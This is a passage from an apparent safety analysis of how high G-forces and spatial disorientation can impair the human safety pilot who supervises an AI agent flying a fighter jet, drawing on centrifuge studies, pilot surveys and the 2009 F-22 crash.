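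People vary widely around these figures. *The +Gz-induced loss of consciousness curve* (Whinnery and Forster, 2013) analysed 888 cases of people passing out in a centrifuge, a cabin on a long rotating arm. When the G rose slowly, they passed out at 7.3 G on average, and the paper put the low end of tolerance at 4.7 G. The 4.7 G figure is close to the calculated limit for a relaxed person, but it is only rough support for that limit because many of the subjects were straining or wearing anti-G suits.

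Vision usually fails before consciousness because blood entering the retina has to overcome the pressure inside the eye, typically about 15 mmHg. In this simple model, the retina therefore loses its blood supply at about 3.6 G. Pressure inside the skull falls along with blood pressure under G, which helps keep some blood flowing to the brain for longer. Pilots first lose their peripheral vision, then the scene dims and loses colour (greyout), and finally they see nothing while still awake (blackout). If the G builds slowly, the pilot can take these changes as a warning to ease off or strain harder.

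A fast pull can remove most of the warning that vision loss gives before a pilot loses consciousness. The brain keeps working for about 5 to 7 seconds on the oxygen it already holds, according to Tripp (2001) in *Enhanced Recovery of Aircrew from G Acceleration Induced Loss of Consciousness (G-LOC)*. The retina has a similar reserve. In an earlier experiment that Whinnery and Forster cite, researchers pressed on people's eyes hard enough to stop the blood supply, and vision took 9.4 seconds on average to black out. If a fast pull cuts off blood to the eyes and brain almost together, vision may fail only just before consciousness, or not noticeably before it.

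### How the G-suit and straining help

Each additional 23 mmHg of blood pressure at the heart lets a pilot tolerate about one more G. At 9 G, the pressure at the heart would have to reach about 211 mmHg, more than twice the resting pressure, just to keep the pressure at the eyes from falling below zero. Pilots make up the difference with equipment and physical effort.

A G-suit has bladders that fill with air and squeeze the legs and abdomen, which keeps more blood in the upper body. It inflates automatically when G rises, so it works even if the pilot is looking elsewhere.

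To perform the anti-G straining manoeuvre, the pilot tenses the calves, thighs, buttocks and abdomen, then takes a sharp breath and holds it to raise the pressure in the chest. About every 3 seconds, the pilot quickly breathes out and in again. If the pilot breathes out for too long, the chest pressure falls and less blood reaches the head.

Straining hard also makes the rest of a safety pilot's job difficult. A pilot holding their breath cannot say more than a word or two to the control room, and the effort takes attention away from watching the agent.

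### How quickly a pilot passes out

Whinnery and Forster's 888 cases of loss of consciousness came from about 723 healthy people, most of them fighter pilots, in two US military centrifuges between 1978 and 1992. When the G-force rose by at least 1 G per second, people passed out an average of 9.1 seconds after it began to rise, with times ranging from 5 to 20 seconds. When it rose by less than 0.2 G per second, the average was 74 seconds.

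Once G was rising at 1 G per second, a faster rise did not make people pass out any sooner, even at 7.6 G per second. After the blood supply fails, the time left before a person passes out depends mainly on the brain's reserve. This result is more favorable for pilots than the curve researchers had relied on since 1956, which was based on only 14 losses of consciousness and suggested that people could pass out in as little as 2 seconds.

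A safety pilot may have less than 5 seconds before losing consciousness. Every run started from 1.7 G or less, so the centrifuge subjects began with a normal blood supply. A pilot in a dogfight may begin the next hard turn before recovering from the last one. The data also include only people who passed out, so they show how long it took but not how likely it was.

People under high G stop performing tasks usefully before they lose consciousness. Tripp had 13 Air Force volunteers ride a centrifuge without straining against the G while they kept a pair of moving crosshairs on a target and did simple sums. Acceleration rose by 3 G per second to slightly above what each person could tolerate. They stopped doing sums 7.4 seconds before passing out and stopped tracking the target 3.2 seconds before.

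If Tripp's volunteers took about 9 seconds to pass out, as most people in Whinnery and Forster's data did, they stopped doing sums less than 2 seconds into the pull. They may have stopped because they could no longer see the digits rather than because they could no longer add. In either case, well before passing out, a safety pilot may be unable to read a closing speed and compare it with a limit.

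### How long the pilot is out of action

People who pass out under high G are still confused when they wake. *Acceleration Induced Loss of Consciousness* (Whinnery and Whinnery, 1988) reviewed videos of 501 episodes. When someone passed out, a warning light and a tone came on, and the person had to switch them off as soon as they could. On average, people were unconscious for 11.9 seconds and then confused for another 16, so they did nothing purposeful for about 28 seconds.

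In about 70% of the episodes, the muscles jerked for around 4 seconds just before the person woke. In a cockpit, a jerking arm could knock a nearby stick or disengage switch.

Flying is much harder than switching off a light, and Tripp's volunteers took another 47 seconds to get their tracking back to within 10% of normal and 64 seconds to do the same with their arithmetic. The table combines these results. The times in its last four rows start when the person passes out.

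| Period | Average |
|---|---|
| Start of a fast pull to passing out (Whinnery and Forster) | 9.1 seconds |
| Unconscious (Whinnery and Whinnery) | 11.9 seconds |
| Unconscious and then confused (Whinnery and Whinnery) | 28 seconds |
| Until tracking is nearly normal (Tripp) | about 71 seconds |
| Until sums are nearly normal (Tripp) | about 88 seconds |

None of these recoveries is quick enough for the fast wingman, which reaches its separation limit in 4 seconds and its leader in 6. The slow wingman takes 20 seconds to reach the limit. An average pilot might wake before then but would still be confused. After 28 seconds the wingman would be 20 feet from the leader. If the pilot slowed it then, it would stop closing about 15 feet from the leader.

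A formation join-up rarely needs enough G to make anyone pass out, so a dive is a more realistic danger. A jet descending at 30 degrees and 450 knots loses more than 10,000 feet in 28 seconds.

In *The +Gz recovery of consciousness curve*, Whinnery, Forster and Rogers (2014) found that people stayed unconscious for 1 to 38 seconds in 760 episodes of G-induced loss of consciousness. They recovered sooner when the G fell quickly. People were unconscious for an average of 8.3 seconds when it fell by at least 1 G per second, and 13.6 seconds when it fell by less than 0.5 G per second.

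Evidence is mixed on whether pilots who have already experienced G-LOC recover faster, as some researchers have hoped, because they recognise what has happened. In an earlier study, the confused period fell from 12 seconds to 3.5 the second time, but Tripp's volunteers passed out once a week for four weeks and did not get any faster. The earlier subjects may have benefited from having both episodes close together, in which case the training would wear off too soon to help a safety pilot.

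### Almost losing consciousness

High G can leave a pilot awake but confused or unable to act, a state called almost loss of consciousness (A-LOC). Symptoms include weakness, twitching, temporary paralysis, poor memory and a dreamlike feeling. Some pilots hear an alarm or radio call and want to respond, but cannot.

That last symptom makes A-LOC hard to detect from outside. A pilot with A-LOC may understand the call but not answer, unlike one with inattentional deafness, who does not notice it. The pilot's eyes may be open and their head upright, so a camera designed to detect distraction or unconsciousness could miss the condition.

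A-LOC also seems to be more common than G-LOC. Wang, Wu and colleagues collected surveys in which military pilots reported whether they had ever experienced either.

| Group | People surveyed | Had experienced G-LOC | Other symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Royal Air Force | 809 | 14.8% | 32.2% had experienced A-LOC |
| Chinese air force | 594 | 8.2% | 51% had dizziness, visual problems or other discomfort |
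| Royal Australian Air Force | 65 | 9% | 98% had visual or cognitive symptoms |
| Turkish Air Force | 82 | 7–10% | Not reported |
| Several countries | 2,259 | 5–10% | Not reported |

These percentages describe what people remember from their flying careers, so they do not give the risk on one flight. They are probably too low, because G-LOC often causes amnesia and a pilot who admits to passing out may have to stop flying. Wang, Wu and colleagues note evidence that high G interferes more with forming new memories than with recalling old ones. A safety pilot may therefore have an incomplete memory of both the agent's behaviour and their own condition during a hard turn.

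Tripp cites an estimate that one G-LOC in three during operational training kills someone or destroys an aircraft. Underreporting probably inflates this proportion, because investigators hear about nearly every crash, while pilots who regain consciousness in time may never report the episode.

Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should treat G-LOC as a gradual loss of function and look for its early signs in pilots' blood flow, breathing, brain activity and behaviour. This approach suits safety pilots better than a single G limit, because a pilot may be unable to supervise long before passing out. But it still needs testing in centrifuges and in flight before anyone can rely on it to decide when to stop a test.

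### The 2009 F-22 crash

On 25 March 2009, David Cooley, a Lockheed Martin test pilot, died after ejecting from an F-22 near Edwards. He was 49 and had flown more than 4,500 hours. Air Force investigators concluded that high G had impaired him without making him pass out.

Cooley was testing how a weapon affected the aircraft in flight. For each of three test points, he rolled upside down at about 25,000 feet and pulled the jet towards the ground at around 1.6 times the speed of sound. Once he reached the required G within the right altitude range, he had to bring the throttles to idle, roll upright and pull out of the dive. Each manoeuvre kept him under high G for about 15 seconds, although the public report omits the exact G levels.

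The first two test points went as planned, but Cooley was already struggling. Four seconds after easing off the second pull, he said "Oh man". People in the control room either did not hear it or did not think it needed attention. He then refuelled in the air and began the third.

| Height above sea level | What happened on the third test point |
|---|---|
| 24,160 feet | Cooley opens a weapons-bay door 1,360 feet too early. |
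| 22,800 feet | The jet meets the test conditions, and he could start to recover. |
| 19,890 feet | He brings the throttles to idle. The nose is 65 degrees down. |
| 18,770 feet | He starts to roll upright, but too weakly to have much effect. |
| 14,880 feet | He makes a full roll input. The nose is 83 degrees down. |
| 7,486 feet | He lets go of the controls to eject. |

On the second test point, by comparison, Cooley had started rolling upright at about 22,000 feet and never went below 13,600. The investigators blamed the crash on the effects of high G on Cooley, which delayed his roll upright by four seconds while the jet lost 6,000 feet. Later simulations confirmed that he was too low to recover by the time he ejected. He ejected at 765 knots, above the seat's 600-knot design limit, and the force of the air killed him.

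The investigators had no measurements of Cooley's blood pressure or brain activity. They ruled out G-LOC because he kept moving the stick and shouted just before ejecting. They inferred A-LOC from his late, weak control inputs and the sound of his breathing. A specialist who listened to the recording found that Cooley had exchanged air every 5 or 6 seconds, instead of every 3, on the first two test points. On the third, he grunted almost continuously, and the specialist could not hear him breathe in.

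The investigators also considered whether Cooley was waiting for a test conductor to call "point complete", which had happened on the first two test points but not on the third. They rejected this because he had already brought the throttles to idle. Cooley had been coughing for several days, and illness can reduce G tolerance, but they did not have enough evidence to say that it contributed. A-LOC remains the best explanation, though the evidence for it is indirect.

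The investigators concluded that Cooley had concentrated so hard on staying conscious that he lost track of his height, speed and dive angle. High G had narrowed his attention, much as target fixation does. A safety pilot who is struggling to stay conscious may similarly fail to monitor the agent.

Cooley also had advantages that a safety pilot may lack. He had practised the manoeuvre in a simulator, flown two warm-up turns and completed two similar test points that morning. He chose when to pull and knew roughly how hard the pull would be.

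### When the AI agent starts the pull

The Los Angeles Times' *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force's leader for a historic* (2024) reports that Frank Kendall experienced 5 G on his flight in the AI-controlled X-62A. That is slightly above the calculated limit for a relaxed person in a reclined seat, so the crew could not safely stay relaxed, at least if the acceleration lasted more than a few seconds.

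Public accounts of the X-62A's other AI flights rarely give G levels. Gray told The Air Current that the team was letting "completely unproven robots" fly the jet and "pull Gs". The flights were rated low-risk, but they could still have involved high G, because ordinary F-16 flying can reach 9 G.

A pilot flying by hand can start straining before moving the stick, but a safety pilot may not know about a turn until the G arrives. If the agent increases the G by 3 G per second from level flight, the aircraft passes 4.3 G after 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who takes about 4.1 seconds to respond, as the surprised airline pilots did in Landman and colleagues' stall experiment, would start straining after the brain had used 3 seconds of its 5-to-7-second reserve. The G-suit and reflexes would slow the use of that reserve, and a pilot who expects hard turns should react faster, but a late start still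 leaves less margin for poor straining technique.

The agent may also make pulling G more dangerous by pushing the nose down first, as pilots do to gain speed. This can reduce Gz below 1 or even make it negative, so blood moves towards the head. Pressure sensors in the neck respond by slowing the heart and relaxing the blood vessels. If a hard pull follows within seconds, the heart is still slow and the vessels are still relaxed, so the safety pilot can tolerate less G. Doctors call this the push-pull effect. For example, if blood pressure at the heart had fallen from 100 mmHg to 80, the calculated limit for a relaxed person in an upright seat would drop from 4.3 G to 3.4.

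A human pilot feels the effects of this sequence and may avoid it or start straining earlier. An agent has no body to protect, so it has no reason to avoid the sequence unless its training or its limits account for the people on board.

High G can also injure the safety pilot's neck. A head and helmet weighing 6 kilograms feel like 30 kilograms at 5 G and 54 at 9 G. Pilots who know a turn is coming can brace their heads against the seat, but a safety pilot may be leaning over a tablet or twisting round to watch the other jet when the agent starts to turn. A pilot with an injured neck might still be able to disengage the agent, but pain could make it hard to look for other aircraft afterwards.

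### What happens if the safety pilot passes out

If the agent is working properly, it can keep flying while the safety pilot is unconscious. This is an advantage over a jet flown by hand, where G-LOC immediately leaves nobody in control. The safety pilot may wake up without the aircraft having come close to any limit.

A fault that requires the safety pilot to intervene may also leave the pilot unable to do so. An agent that wrongly pulls too hard towards the ground can cause G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC) in the same manoeuvre. A safety case that multiplied the probability of agent failure by the probability of G-LOC would then underestimate the risk, because the two events are not independent.

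The agent may also keep the pilot unconscious for longer. When a pilot flying by hand passes out, their grip usually relaxes and the G falls. In the centrifuge studies, the operators stopped the machine as soon as they saw someone lose consciousness. An agent that has no data on the pilot's condition may hold the turn. The pilot has also stopped straining, so even less blood reaches the brain. Whinnery and colleagues point out that someone who passes out while straining at high G suddenly has far less protection. A pilot whose agent keeps pulling would therefore probably stay unconscious for longer than the average of about 10 seconds.

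A safety trip that ends the manoeuvre would reduce the G, but it would also hand the aircraft to a safety pilot who may be unconscious or confused. Auto GCAS flies a recovery by itself when a crash into terrain is imminent, so it does not depend on the safety pilot waking up in time. It has saved F-16 pilots who had passed out.

### How well the evidence fits a safety pilot

In one way, the centrifuge data fit a safety pilot better than a pilot flying by hand. In most of the rapid-onset runs, a machine raised the G to a preset level, so the subject, like a safety pilot, did not control it. But the subjects knew that a run was starting and had nothing outside to watch, whereas a safety pilot has less warning and more to do.

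The survey evidence is less useful. The figures that Wang, Wu and colleagues list do not separate people flying the aircraft from those riding along. Tripp summarises another survey, in which 73% of military aviators who reported A-LOC were in control of their aircraft at the time. The other 27% presumably were not, so A-LOC can also affect passengers and instructors. But the survey does not show that they are at higher risk, because that depends on how often people fly in each role.

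Only 53% of the aviators who were in control of the aircraft reported straining when almost loss of consciousness (A-LOC) occurred. Safety pilots are unlikely to do better when the autonomous system controls the turn.

### Reducing the risk before a test

Cutting the agent's G onset rate from 6 G per second to 3 would give the pilot slightly longer to start straining, but Whinnery and Forster's results suggest that a pilot who does not strain will pass out after about the same time. Limiting peak G and how long it lasts should help more, as should giving the pilot enough time to recover between hard turns. The team could also keep the agent from pulling hard just after pushing the nose down. These limits restrict what the test can show about the agent's fighting ability, but many early test points do not need maximum performance.

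A warning before each hard turn would let the pilot brace and begin straining. The agent's software has the command before the jet responds, but this may be only a fraction of a second earlier. To give a useful warning, the agent would have to commit to a turn a second or two in advance, which could put it at a disadvantage in a dogfight. Warnings would be easier to give in planned manoeuvres.

The safety pilot can also fly the warm-up turns by hand. Cooley used the first turn to check that his suit and aircraft were working, and the second, harder one to prepare for the test. Such turns may reveal a badly fitting suit or an unusually tired pilot before the agent takes over, but they cannot prepare a pilot for an unexpected pull.

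Cockpit recordings may be the simplest way to check a safety pilot's breathing and straining. Cooley had made similar breathing errors on a high-G flight two days before the crash, but investigators compared the recordings only after the crash. A test team could review the recordings from a safety pilot's first few AI flights and match the sound to the G readings. This would show whether the pilot breathed correctly and whether they started straining before the agent pulled or only after the G had increased.

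## Spatial disorientation

Unlike a pilot incapacitated by high G, a spatially disoriented pilot can still act, but does so on a false sense of how the aircraft is moving. The pilot may feel alert and confident while rolling the aircraft towards the ground.

### How pilots sense which way is up

The inner ear has two kinds of motion sensor. The semicircular canals, three in each ear, detect rotation. Each is a ring of fluid with a flexible membrane across it. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind and bends the membrane, and hair cells signal the movement to the brain. The otolith organs detect gravity and straight-line acceleration. They contain tiny crystals on a membrane, which slides over hair cells when the head tilts or speeds up.

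The canals respond to changes in rotation, so they don't sense a sustained turn accurately. The fluid gradually catches up with the canal wall, and the membrane springs back. According to *Orientation in Aviation* (2015), a U.S. Air Force guide for aircrew, this takes about 10 to 20 seconds in a steady spin, after which the pilot no longer feels any rotation. When the rotation stops, the fluid keeps moving and bends the membrane the other way, so the pilot feels a turn in the opposite direction.

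The otoliths respond to gravity and acceleration added together and cannot separate them. Stott (2013) points out in *Orientation and disorientation in aviation* that a mechanical accelerometer would give the same reading. He thinks researchers blame the inner ear too much for disorientation. One Royal Air Force pilot lost all inner-ear balance function after taking an antibiotic, then flew transport aircraft for 10 years before anyone diagnosed the loss. In a laboratory study, people without a working inner ear felt the same false tilt during acceleration as everyone else, presumably from the pressure of the seat. Selecting pilots with better balance would therefore not solve the problem.

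A pilot who can see the horizon stays oriented with almost no effort, mostly through peripheral vision. Without a visible horizon, the pilot has to read the attitude indicator, which shows how far the nose and wings are tilted. Reading it takes central vision and deliberate attention, and a safety pilot may be using both to watch the autonomous agent.

### An unfelt bank and a false climb

Laboratory measurements give a rule, known as Mulder's law, for when people notice that they are rotating. If the rotation speeds up for less than 10 seconds, they notice it only when:

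> angular acceleration × time > about 2.5 degrees per second

The left side is the rate of rotation reached. If an agent starts a roll gently and holds it at 1 degree per second, the rate stays below the threshold:

> 1 degree per second × 20 seconds = 20 degrees of unfelt bank

Stott expects the threshold to be much higher in flight, especially for a distracted pilot. The pilot does not feel the tilt either, because in a balanced turn the combined force still points straight at the cockpit floor. Holding height at 20 degrees of bank makes the pilot only 6% heavier, which is easy to miss. If the wings don't produce 6% more lift, the aircraft begins to sink. Ignoring changes in pitch and speed, it loses nearly 100 feet in the first 10 seconds at that bank, and the descent keeps speeding up.

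The second calculation concerns acceleration. When the aircraft speeds up, the combined force on the pilot points down and backwards, and the body takes this direction as vertical. With both quantities in g, the false pitch is:

> felt pitch = arctan(forward acceleration ÷ force along the spine)

A forward acceleration of 0.3 g in level flight feels like a climb with the nose up by arctan(0.3), or about 17 degrees. Pushing the nose down makes the feeling stronger. If the push halves the force along the spine to 0.5 g, the felt pitch rises to arctan(0.6), or 31 degrees, although the aircraft may already be descending. Stott describes a type of accident, first recognised in the Second World War, in which pilots taking off on dark nights flew into the ground this way.

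Slowing down has the opposite effect. The safety pilot rescuing the fast wingman slows it by 10 feet per second every second, or about 0.31 g, so the recovery would feel like a 17-degree dive. A pilot who believed that feeling would pull up while still closing on the leader. The formula describes only the direction of the force. A clear view of the horizon should override the false sensation, but in haze the pilot may have little else to rely on.

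### Illusions during a turn

The leans begin when the aircraft rolls too slowly for the pilot to feel. Suppose the agent rolls slowly to 20 degrees left, then quickly back to level. The pilot feels only the second roll, so the aircraft seems to bank right, and the pilot may lean left to feel upright. Stott argues that the leans seldom endanger a flight, because trained pilots notice that the feeling conflicts with their instruments and follow the instruments. But the Air Force guide attributes a 2007 F-16 mishap to the leans. Stott's argument also depends on the pilot having time to compare the feeling with the instruments, which a sudden takeover may not allow.

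The Coriolis illusion occurs when a pilot moves their head during a prolonged turn, after the fluid in one set of inner-ear canals has caught up with the turn. If the pilot tilts their head down towards a tablet, those canals move into a new plane while the fluid keeps its old motion. The pilot feels a rotation that is not happening, often as tumbling.

The G-excess illusion comes from the otoliths. Under high G, their weighted membrane slides further for the same head tilt. In a crude model, the slide is proportional to G times the sine of the tilt. At 2 G, a head tilt of 20 degrees produces a slide of 2 × sin 20°, or 0.68, which at 1 G would mean a tilt of 43 degrees. Real errors may be much smaller. But a pilot who looks out to the left during a left turn can feel less bank than there is and add more to compensate. The Air Force guide warns that several such small corrections can quickly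 lead to a severe overbank and a descent.

This illusion matters for safety pilots because they often turn to watch another jet while the agent pulls hard. The illusion does not affect the agent, so the bank will not necessarily increase while the agent is flying. The danger comes when the pilot takes over and starts correcting from a misjudged bank angle.

In *Factors of significance for the ability of fighter pilots*, Brink, Keramidas and colleagues (2023) measured a related error in a centrifuge. Twelve pilots sat through six-minute runs at up to 2.5 G, with the cabin tilted up to 66 degrees as it would be in a turn, and they generally underestimated the tilt.

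These illusions are common. *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft* (Kim and Kirollos, 2026) lists the share of aircrew who reported each illusion in four military surveys. The last row covers pilots who rolled the wrong way after misreading the aircraft's bank.

| Experience | Poland (176 people) | UK (78) | US Air Force (2,582) | Netherlands (368) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
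| Leans | 41% | 92% | 76% | 67% |
| Coriolis | 41% | 66% | 61% | 57% |
| G-excess | 15% | 33% | 36% | 37% |
| Roll-reversal error | 37% | 31% | 23% | 24% |

The table is a poor guide to danger because pilots can recognise an illusion only if they know the aircraft's true attitude. Stott cites an unpublished survey in which 100 pilots described their most recent episode of disorientation. Five of these incidents had put safety at risk, and in four of the five the pilot could not say which illusion was responsible.

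### Unrecognised, recognised and incapacitating

In unrecognised disorientation, the pilot does not know anything is wrong. The Air Force guide describes a pilot who took off last in a group of four and searched for the others on radar. The acceleration made the aircraft seem to be climbing when its nose was 3 degrees low and it was descending at 2,000 to 3,000 feet per minute. The pilot kept flying by this false sensation and hit the ground.

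In recognised disorientation, the pilot senses a conflict but may not know the cause. Pilots often suspect a faulty instrument, and some have tapped the display to see whether it was stuck. A safety pilot may also suspect the agent. If the agent is flying level but the pilot feels a steep bank, the pilot may take over to correct it and put the aircraft into a real bank.

In incapacitating disorientation, the pilot knows something is wrong but cannot recover. Fast rolling can make the eyes flick back and forth so that the pilot cannot read the instruments. The guide's example is an F-15E pilot who reported an uncontrollable roll on a clear day and died after ejecting. Investigators could not establish whether the pilot or a mechanical fault caused the roll, so the case is weak evidence of how often such incapacitation happens.

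Unrecognised spatial disorientation accounts for most disorientation accidents. In 85% of British military accidents involving disorientation between 1983 and 2002, it was still unrecognised when the crash became inevitable. Half of the accidents involved distraction.

Dixon, Clark and Endsley (2026), in *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, asked 13 pilots how episodes of disorientation unfold. The pilots estimated that they typically take 1 to 15 seconds to recognise that they are disoriented. They then look at the instruments, work out what the aircraft is doing and make a correction if needed. Feeling normal again can take from tens of seconds to minutes.

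The fast wingman leaves 1.5 seconds for everything before the recovery, so even the low end of that range takes most of that time. The estimates come only from the memories of pilots who survived, so the longest and most dangerous episodes are probably missing.

### How often disorientation kills

Estimates of how many accidents involve disorientation vary across military reviews. Kim and Kirollos list shares from 4% of the most serious French air force accidents in 2000–2004 to 56.5% of major Greek ones in 1990–2005. Estimates also differ for the US Air Force alone. Kim and Kirollos give 13.2% of its Class A mishaps, the most serious category, for 1993–2002, while *USAF Spatial Disorientation Survey*, by Matthews, Previc and Bunting, reports 20.2% for 1991–2000.

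Differing definitions explain some of the spread in estimates. Investigators also often have to infer disorientation from the weather and the manoeuvre because the pilot is dead. Gibb, Ercoline and Scharff (2011) argue in *Spatial Disorientation* that reports miss many cases. Their estimate is at the high end, with disorientation accounting for nearly 33% of all mishaps and almost all of those cases being fatal.

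There is stronger evidence that these accidents are unusually deadly. Between fiscal years 2003 and 2011, disorientation played a part in an estimated 33 US Air Force mishaps, or 13% of the total, but those mishaps caused 41% of the deaths. By these figures, disorientation mishaps killed nearly five times as many people per mishap as the others. Dixon and colleagues cite a separate analysis of two decades of US Air Force data, in which more than 60% of disorientation mishaps were fatal and were 2.85 times as likely to be fatal as other Class A mishaps. Over 21 years, disorientation contributed to 101 deaths and $2.32 billion in US Air Force aircraft losses, according to *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* (2026).

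The overall accident rate for British military helicopters fell from 4.1 per 100,000 flying hours in 1983–1992 to 2.4 in 1993–2002. The rate of accidents involving disorientation stayed at 1.0, so their share of all accidents rose from 24% to 42%.

Recent military figures are harder to find. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* attributes 20–38% of fatal military accidents worldwide to disorientation, but the data behind such estimates are often old. The most recent figure Kim and Kirollos give is for civil aviation, where disorientation accounted for 7.4% of fatal accidents in the US accident database from 2003 to 2021. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reports that Class A mishap rates across the US military generally rose from 2020 to 2024, but overall rates cannot show whether disorientation contributed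 to the rise. None of these figures separate pilots who were flying from those who were supervising.

### Rolling the wrong way

On most attitude indicators, the aircraft symbol stays still and the horizon line tilts behind it. When the aircraft banks right, the left end of the line drops. A pilot who briefly mistakes the line for the wings sees a left bank and rolls right, which makes the real bank steeper. Researchers call this a roll-reversal error.

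*In-flight Spatial Disorientation Induces Roll Reversal Errors when Using the Attitude Indicator* (Landman, Davies and colleagues, 2019) tested whether disorientation makes roll reversal errors more likely. Forty non-pilots sat blindfolded in a light aircraft while an experimenter manoeuvred it, then took off their blindfolds and tried to level the wings using the attitude indicator.

After a roll to 10 degrees that was too slow to feel, 23% of participants first moved the stick the wrong way. In another run, the experimenter rolled slowly to 20 degrees and then quickly back to 10, so participants felt a bank on the opposite side, and 58% made this error. When the quick roll went all the way back to level, 63% made an unnecessary correction, even though the instrument showed level wings. Many participants apparently acted on what they felt without properly reading the display.

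Airline pilots make the mistake less often, but they still make it. In *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon*, van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues (2020) gave 18 airline pilots a task much like a safety pilot's takeover. The autopilot flew while the pilot worked on a tablet beside the seat. Then the attitude indicator and outside view went dark, an alert signalled that the autopilot had disconnected, and in some runs the simulator made a quick roll that the pilot could feel. When the attitude indicator reappeared, the pilot had to level the wings immediately.

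| What the pilot felt and saw | Errors on first attempt | Errors over four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No roll felt, 30-degree bank shown | 11.1% | 6.9% |
| Roll felt, 30-degree bank shown on the opposite side | 38.9% | 19.4% |
| Roll felt, level wings shown | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row suggests that the pilots did look at the instrument. If they had acted only on the roll they felt, they would have made errors there too. More likely, they expected a bank to one side and misread the display to match. *Expectation Causes Misperception of the Attitude Indicator in Nonpilots* (2020) supports this explanation. In that experiment, 20 people in a stationary simulator formed a false expectation from the outside view alone, which made them misread the indicator.

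The first attempt is the best guide to a real failure because pilots get no practice runs before a real one. Seven of the 18 pilots made an error on their first attempt, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Pilots with under 5,000 flying hours made errors at almost the same rate as those with over 10,000.

Safety pilots may make fewer errors in flight, because they can sometimes take longer to respond, whereas the experimenters told the pilots to respond at once. The errors were small, adding about 4 degrees of bank on average before the pilot corrected them. This would hardly matter at high altitude, but a wingman beside its leader has less room for even a brief roll in the wrong direction.

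### Flying compared with supervising

A pilot who rolls the aircraft by hand knows about the roll even if the inner ear misses it, but a supervising pilot has to feel or see it. Laurens and Angelaki describe a possible biological basis for this difference in *A unified internal model theory to resolve the paradox*. When people move themselves, the brain seems to use its own commands to predict the resulting sensations and cancel them out, which it can't do when something else moves them. But the same advantage may not apply to flying by hand, because moving a stick is different from moving one's own head.

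Flying by hand could also make a roll harder to notice, because the pilot is busier. In *Roll rate perceptual thresholds in active and passive curve driving simulation*, Kemeny, Nesti and colleagues name the driver's effort in controlling the vehicle as one of the factors that affect the threshold for feeling tilt, which simulator designers usually treat as constant. A driving simulator differs greatly from a fighter, but many pilots have let a bank develop while flying by hand.

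It is plausible but unproven that supervising increases disorientation, because none of these experiments compared pilots flying and supervising the same aircraft motion. The airline pilots in the simulator always took over from automation, and Brink's fighter pilots never controlled the centrifuge. Researchers could test the claim by having one pilot fly a series of turns in a simulator, replaying the motion to a second pilot who only monitors it, and then asking both to level the wings.

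Where the safety pilot looks is a stronger reason to expect extra risk. The Air Force guide singles out formation flying, especially at night or in cloud, because a wingman watches the leader instead of the horizon or the instruments. In 2011, an A-10 pilot flying this way in cloud lost sight of the leader, switched to instruments, became disoriented and ejected. A safety pilot who takes over from an agent in formation has to make the same switch while also finding out what the agent was doing.

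Two pilots can also become disoriented together. Stott describes a helicopter approaching a North Sea oil platform at night while both pilots searched for its lights. The nose rose gradually to 22 degrees, but the helicopter still felt level. The pilots thought they were high above the platform until the helicopter hit the sea about 300 metres short of it. Everyone on board survived.

Disorientation also uses up attention that the pilot needs for the rest of the takeover. When Evertsen and colleagues disoriented helicopter pilots in a simulator, the pilots spent more time looking at the artificial horizon and solved arithmetic problems more slowly and less accurately. Looking at the artificial horizon is the right response, but it leaves less attention for the other aircraft.

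### Daylight, attitude checks and automatic levelling

Flying in daylight and clear weather removes much of the risk. In the British accident data, night flying roughly doubled the risk of an accident involving disorientation, and cloud or poor visibility roughly tripled it. But some risk remains even if a test team assumes daytime flight, as at least one published hazard analysis does. In *Survey of severe spatial disorientation episodes* (2009), Japanese fighter pilots reported that 47.3% of their disorientation experiences happened by day. The pilots may have flown many more hours by day, and the night episodes were more severe, so this figure does not mean that day and night are almost equally risky.

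A hard dogfight can disorient a pilot even under a clear sky. In one case from the Air Force guide, a pilot on a training flight over water had unlimited visibility and a distinct horizon. After several quick rolls, the pilot was watching two opponents and thought the jet was level, when it was banked 90 degrees left. The pilot rolled further left and pulled, which pointed the jet at the sea. Alerted by the noise of the air, the pilot pulled 12.5 G and levelled out 2,000 feet above the water. A safety pilot watching an agent's opponent could lose track of the horizon in the same way.

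Checking the attitude indicator before moving the stick is a quick safeguard, and Landman and colleagues recommend looking twice. In their flights with a misleading roll, people who made the correct input took 0.67 seconds on average to respond, compared with 0.39 seconds for those who made the wrong one. The extra quarter of a second is acceptable at almost any test point. But the airline pilots took about 2 seconds to respond and still made errors, so a longer look may not be enough if the pilot expects the wrong answer.

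Preventing the pilot from forming the false expectation would probably help more. The safety pilot could add the attitude indicator to the fixed scan used against target fixation, and the control room could state the bank angle when it calls for a takeover. The Air Force guide recommends that a flight leader make a similar call to a disoriented wingman, giving the height, bank and speed. The caller needs correct data, which another person in the cockpit may not have. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spatial Disorientation Doomed U-28A Aircrew* reports that four people died in Djibouti in 2012 because their crew did not recognise the aircraft's position.

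Practice may also help. Seven of the 18 airline pilots made the error on their first attempt with the misleading roll, but none did on their fourth. Nobody knows how long that improvement lasts, so a test team might repeat the exercise shortly before flying. The exercise should include cases where the aircraft is already level, because a safety pilot also needs to recognise when no correction is needed. The pilots Dixon and colleagues interviewed thought training helped them anticipate disorientation and perhaps notice it sooner, but did little to help them recover from it.

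Automatic levelling does not rely on the pilot's inner ear. The Air Force guide advises a disoriented pilot to hand control to another qualified pilot or consider using the autopilot. On an AI testbed, the pilot could press a button that rolls the wings level and brings the nose to the horizon. This would prevent a roll-reversal error, but the pilot would still have to recognise that they were disoriented, and in most disorientation accidents the pilot did not.

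The levelling manoeuvre may itself feel wrong to the pilot. If the aircraft has drifted into a bank that the pilot did not feel, a quick automatic roll back to level reproduces the motion that causes the leans. The pilot would then feel banked the other way and might resist the correction. According to the Air Force guide, symptoms generally fade after 30 to 60 seconds of straight and level flight, so the software should keep control for at least that long unless the pilot deliberately overrides it. The software would also need the positions of other aircraft, because in close formation a roll to level can turn the jet towards the lead aircraft.

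## Rating pilot impairment in conventional test hazard analysis

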